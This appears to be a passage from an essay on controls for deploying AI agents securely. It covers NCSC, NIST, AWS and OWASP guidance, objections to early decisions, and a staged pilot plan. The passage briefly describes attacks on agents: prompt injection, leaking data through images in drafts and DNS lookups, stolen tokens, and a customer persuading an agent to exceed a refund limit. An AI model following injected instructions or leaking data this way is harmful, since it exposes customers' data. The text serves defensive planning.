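In interim advice added on 20 August 2026, the NCSC said a company should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes three levels: the agent suggests and a person acts, the agent acts with a person approving each step, or the agent acts alone. Controls should be stronger when the agent acts more freely.

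The company should then examine the agent's prompts, tools, networks and services for ways they could go wrong. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also recommends a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and a way to stop the agent immediately. Where possible, the network should block every connection that the company hasn't specifically allowed. This covers outbound traffic, which is missing from the list of prerequisites.

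NIST has published several documents. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which bear directly on thefts like Drift's. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October as the second post in NIST's series on agent identity. The agency's concept paper on the same subject was a request for comments and set no requirements. According to IDMWORKS, an identity management consultancy, the paper covers authentication, authorisation, audit and the prevention of prompt injection.

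*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it wouldn't cover a leak caused by prompt injection, though the practices would still help a company respond to one.

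OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a top ten of risks for agentic applications. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend OWASP's work as a starting point for threat modelling. A team can use such a list to decide what to examine, but it still has to set its own launch conditions. The agencies also warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications focuses on weaknesses in the models, so it may miss attacks specific to agents.

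AWS presented its strategy for agents on 1 December 2026. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." The joint guidance likewise says that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

AWS also announced services to enforce this. CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026) explains that IAM for Agents gives each agent its own identity and records its actions in CloudTrail. Another service, Greenlight, converts a company's plain-language rules into mathematical logic. It checks each action against those rules after the model chooses it but before it takes effect. If the refund limit is $200 and a customer persuades an agent to issue $201, Greenlight blocks the refund.

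This is a hard boundary, but it is only as good as the rule. A dishonest customer could still get $200, or ask for $200 several times unless another rule limits the total. Companies have little experience with these services, and one that builds every agent's identity and rules on them may find it hard to move to another cloud. Hinchcliffe (2026) argues in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* that AWS wants to govern agents' work as well as supply the computing power.

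The agencies and AWS agree that each agent needs its own identity and that the company should set the agent's limits outside the model. They disagree about what agents should do once those limits exist. In their joint guidance, the agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, treats such limited use as the problem to solve. He told the conference that without more trust in agents, "you are only going to use them for small tasks".

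A strict reading of the joint guidance would rule out the furniture shop's support agent, which handles customers' names and orders. Many companies have already gone further. Cunningham (2026), of the security company Darktrace, wrote in August that organisations were putting agents into production while standards and controls remained unsettled. Most organisations in the SANS survey already used agents or automations that need credentials. Those companies now have to decide what to settle before the next agent and which existing credentials to replace first.

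### Objections to deciding early

A team often can't say which permissions an agent will need until people have used it. That is a good reason not to fix a complete list in advance, but the team can still decide beforehand how the agent will get permissions. It can start with a short list and extend it when the agent hits a limit. Adding permissions is also easier than removing them, because a missing permission causes an error that someone reports, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until an attacker uses it.

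Better models may also reduce the problem without a redesign. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded far less often against GPT-6 Astra than against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But even if later models cut the success rate much further, an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts may still get through.

Better models may eventually make resource-intensive designs such as CaMeL unnecessary for many tasks. Agents will still need narrow credentials, because attackers can steal data without having to get past a model, as the Drift thieves did.

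The objection that controls remove useful functions applies most strongly to limits on data and recipients. The shop's redesigned agent can't send an invoice to a customer's accountant, and agents built with CaMeL complete fewer tasks. Separate identities, short-lived tokens and logs take engineering time, but a customer would hardly notice them. A company that finds the limits on data and recipients too restrictive can still adopt these other controls before launch.

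Postponing agents may also reduce security in some cases. ASD (2026), the Australian agency behind the joint guidance, expects that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defenders. Darktrace (2026) reports that 87 percent of security professionals see more AI-driven threats and that few feel ready to stop them, but its survey covers readiness for attacks rather than readiness to deploy agents. The Palo Alto Networks survey is more relevant to deployment because it found that far fewer organisations could define what their agents could access than could explain what the agents were for.

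A long delay could also drive employees to set up their own agents with their own passwords. The company's first agent would then already have shipped, with permissions that nobody had reviewed. This risk is a strong reason not to spend a year in committee meetings, but a weaker reason not to make five decisions quickly and offer staff an approved agent with a narrow job. The summary of *The biggest AI security risk is doing nothing* (Bastiaensen, 2026) warns of damage to companies that use AI without clear governance, although the headline might suggest a case for speed.

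Some companies may prefer to wait until the standards settle. The NCSC says formal guidance will replace its August advice. NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents in November and is accepting comments until 18 December. Later standards may well change how a token describes the agent and the user it works for, but they are unlikely to recommend shared administrator keys or agents without logs. A company can make later changes easier by handling tokens in one place, such as a broker, instead of separately in every agent.

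### Pilots with harmless data or no way out

Many companies will want a middle course, trying an agent where it can't do much harm. The NCSC advises companies to begin with tightly bounded pilots and widen the scope as they gain confidence. The joint guidance likewise suggests phased deployment, with more access and autonomy at each stage and a way to withdraw them after a failure.

Such a pilot does refute the strictest version of the argument, that a company must settle its whole architecture before any agent runs. The shop can learn whether a model sorts tickets correctly before it decides who may receive replies. But a pilot is safe only because someone has already decided to withhold real data or an outbound channel. For the choices that matter most, it applies the argument one stage at a time:

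| Stage | What the agent reads | Who sends the reply | What the shop needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented tickets and customers | Nobody | A separate identity, logs and a copy of the database with no real records |
| 2 | Real tickets and one customer's orders at a time | An employee | Short-lived tokens and drafts without links or images |
| 3 | The same | The agent | Fixed recipients, an outbound allowlist and a way to stop the agent |

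The first stage can't leak customers' data as long as the agent's credentials work only on the copy. If the agent still had the administrator's key from the original pilot, an injected instruction could reach the real database. This stage is also a limited test, because developers invent tidier tickets than customers write.

The second stage is a better test but carries more risk. Although the agent has no sending tool, an image in a draft could still leak data through the employee's browser, as in EchoLeak. The shop has to check that this channel is closed, including for DNS lookups, before it relies on this stage to protect real orders.

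The danger is greatest at the end of a successful pilot. Managers want to launch, and the quickest way is to keep the agent's settings and connect the remaining systems. As with AgentCore's default role, a developer in a hurry has little reason to replace permissions that work. The shop can guard against this by making the agent's credentials expire when the pilot ends. The agent would then stop working until someone issued new credentials, and that person would have to decide which systems and data it should be able to reach.
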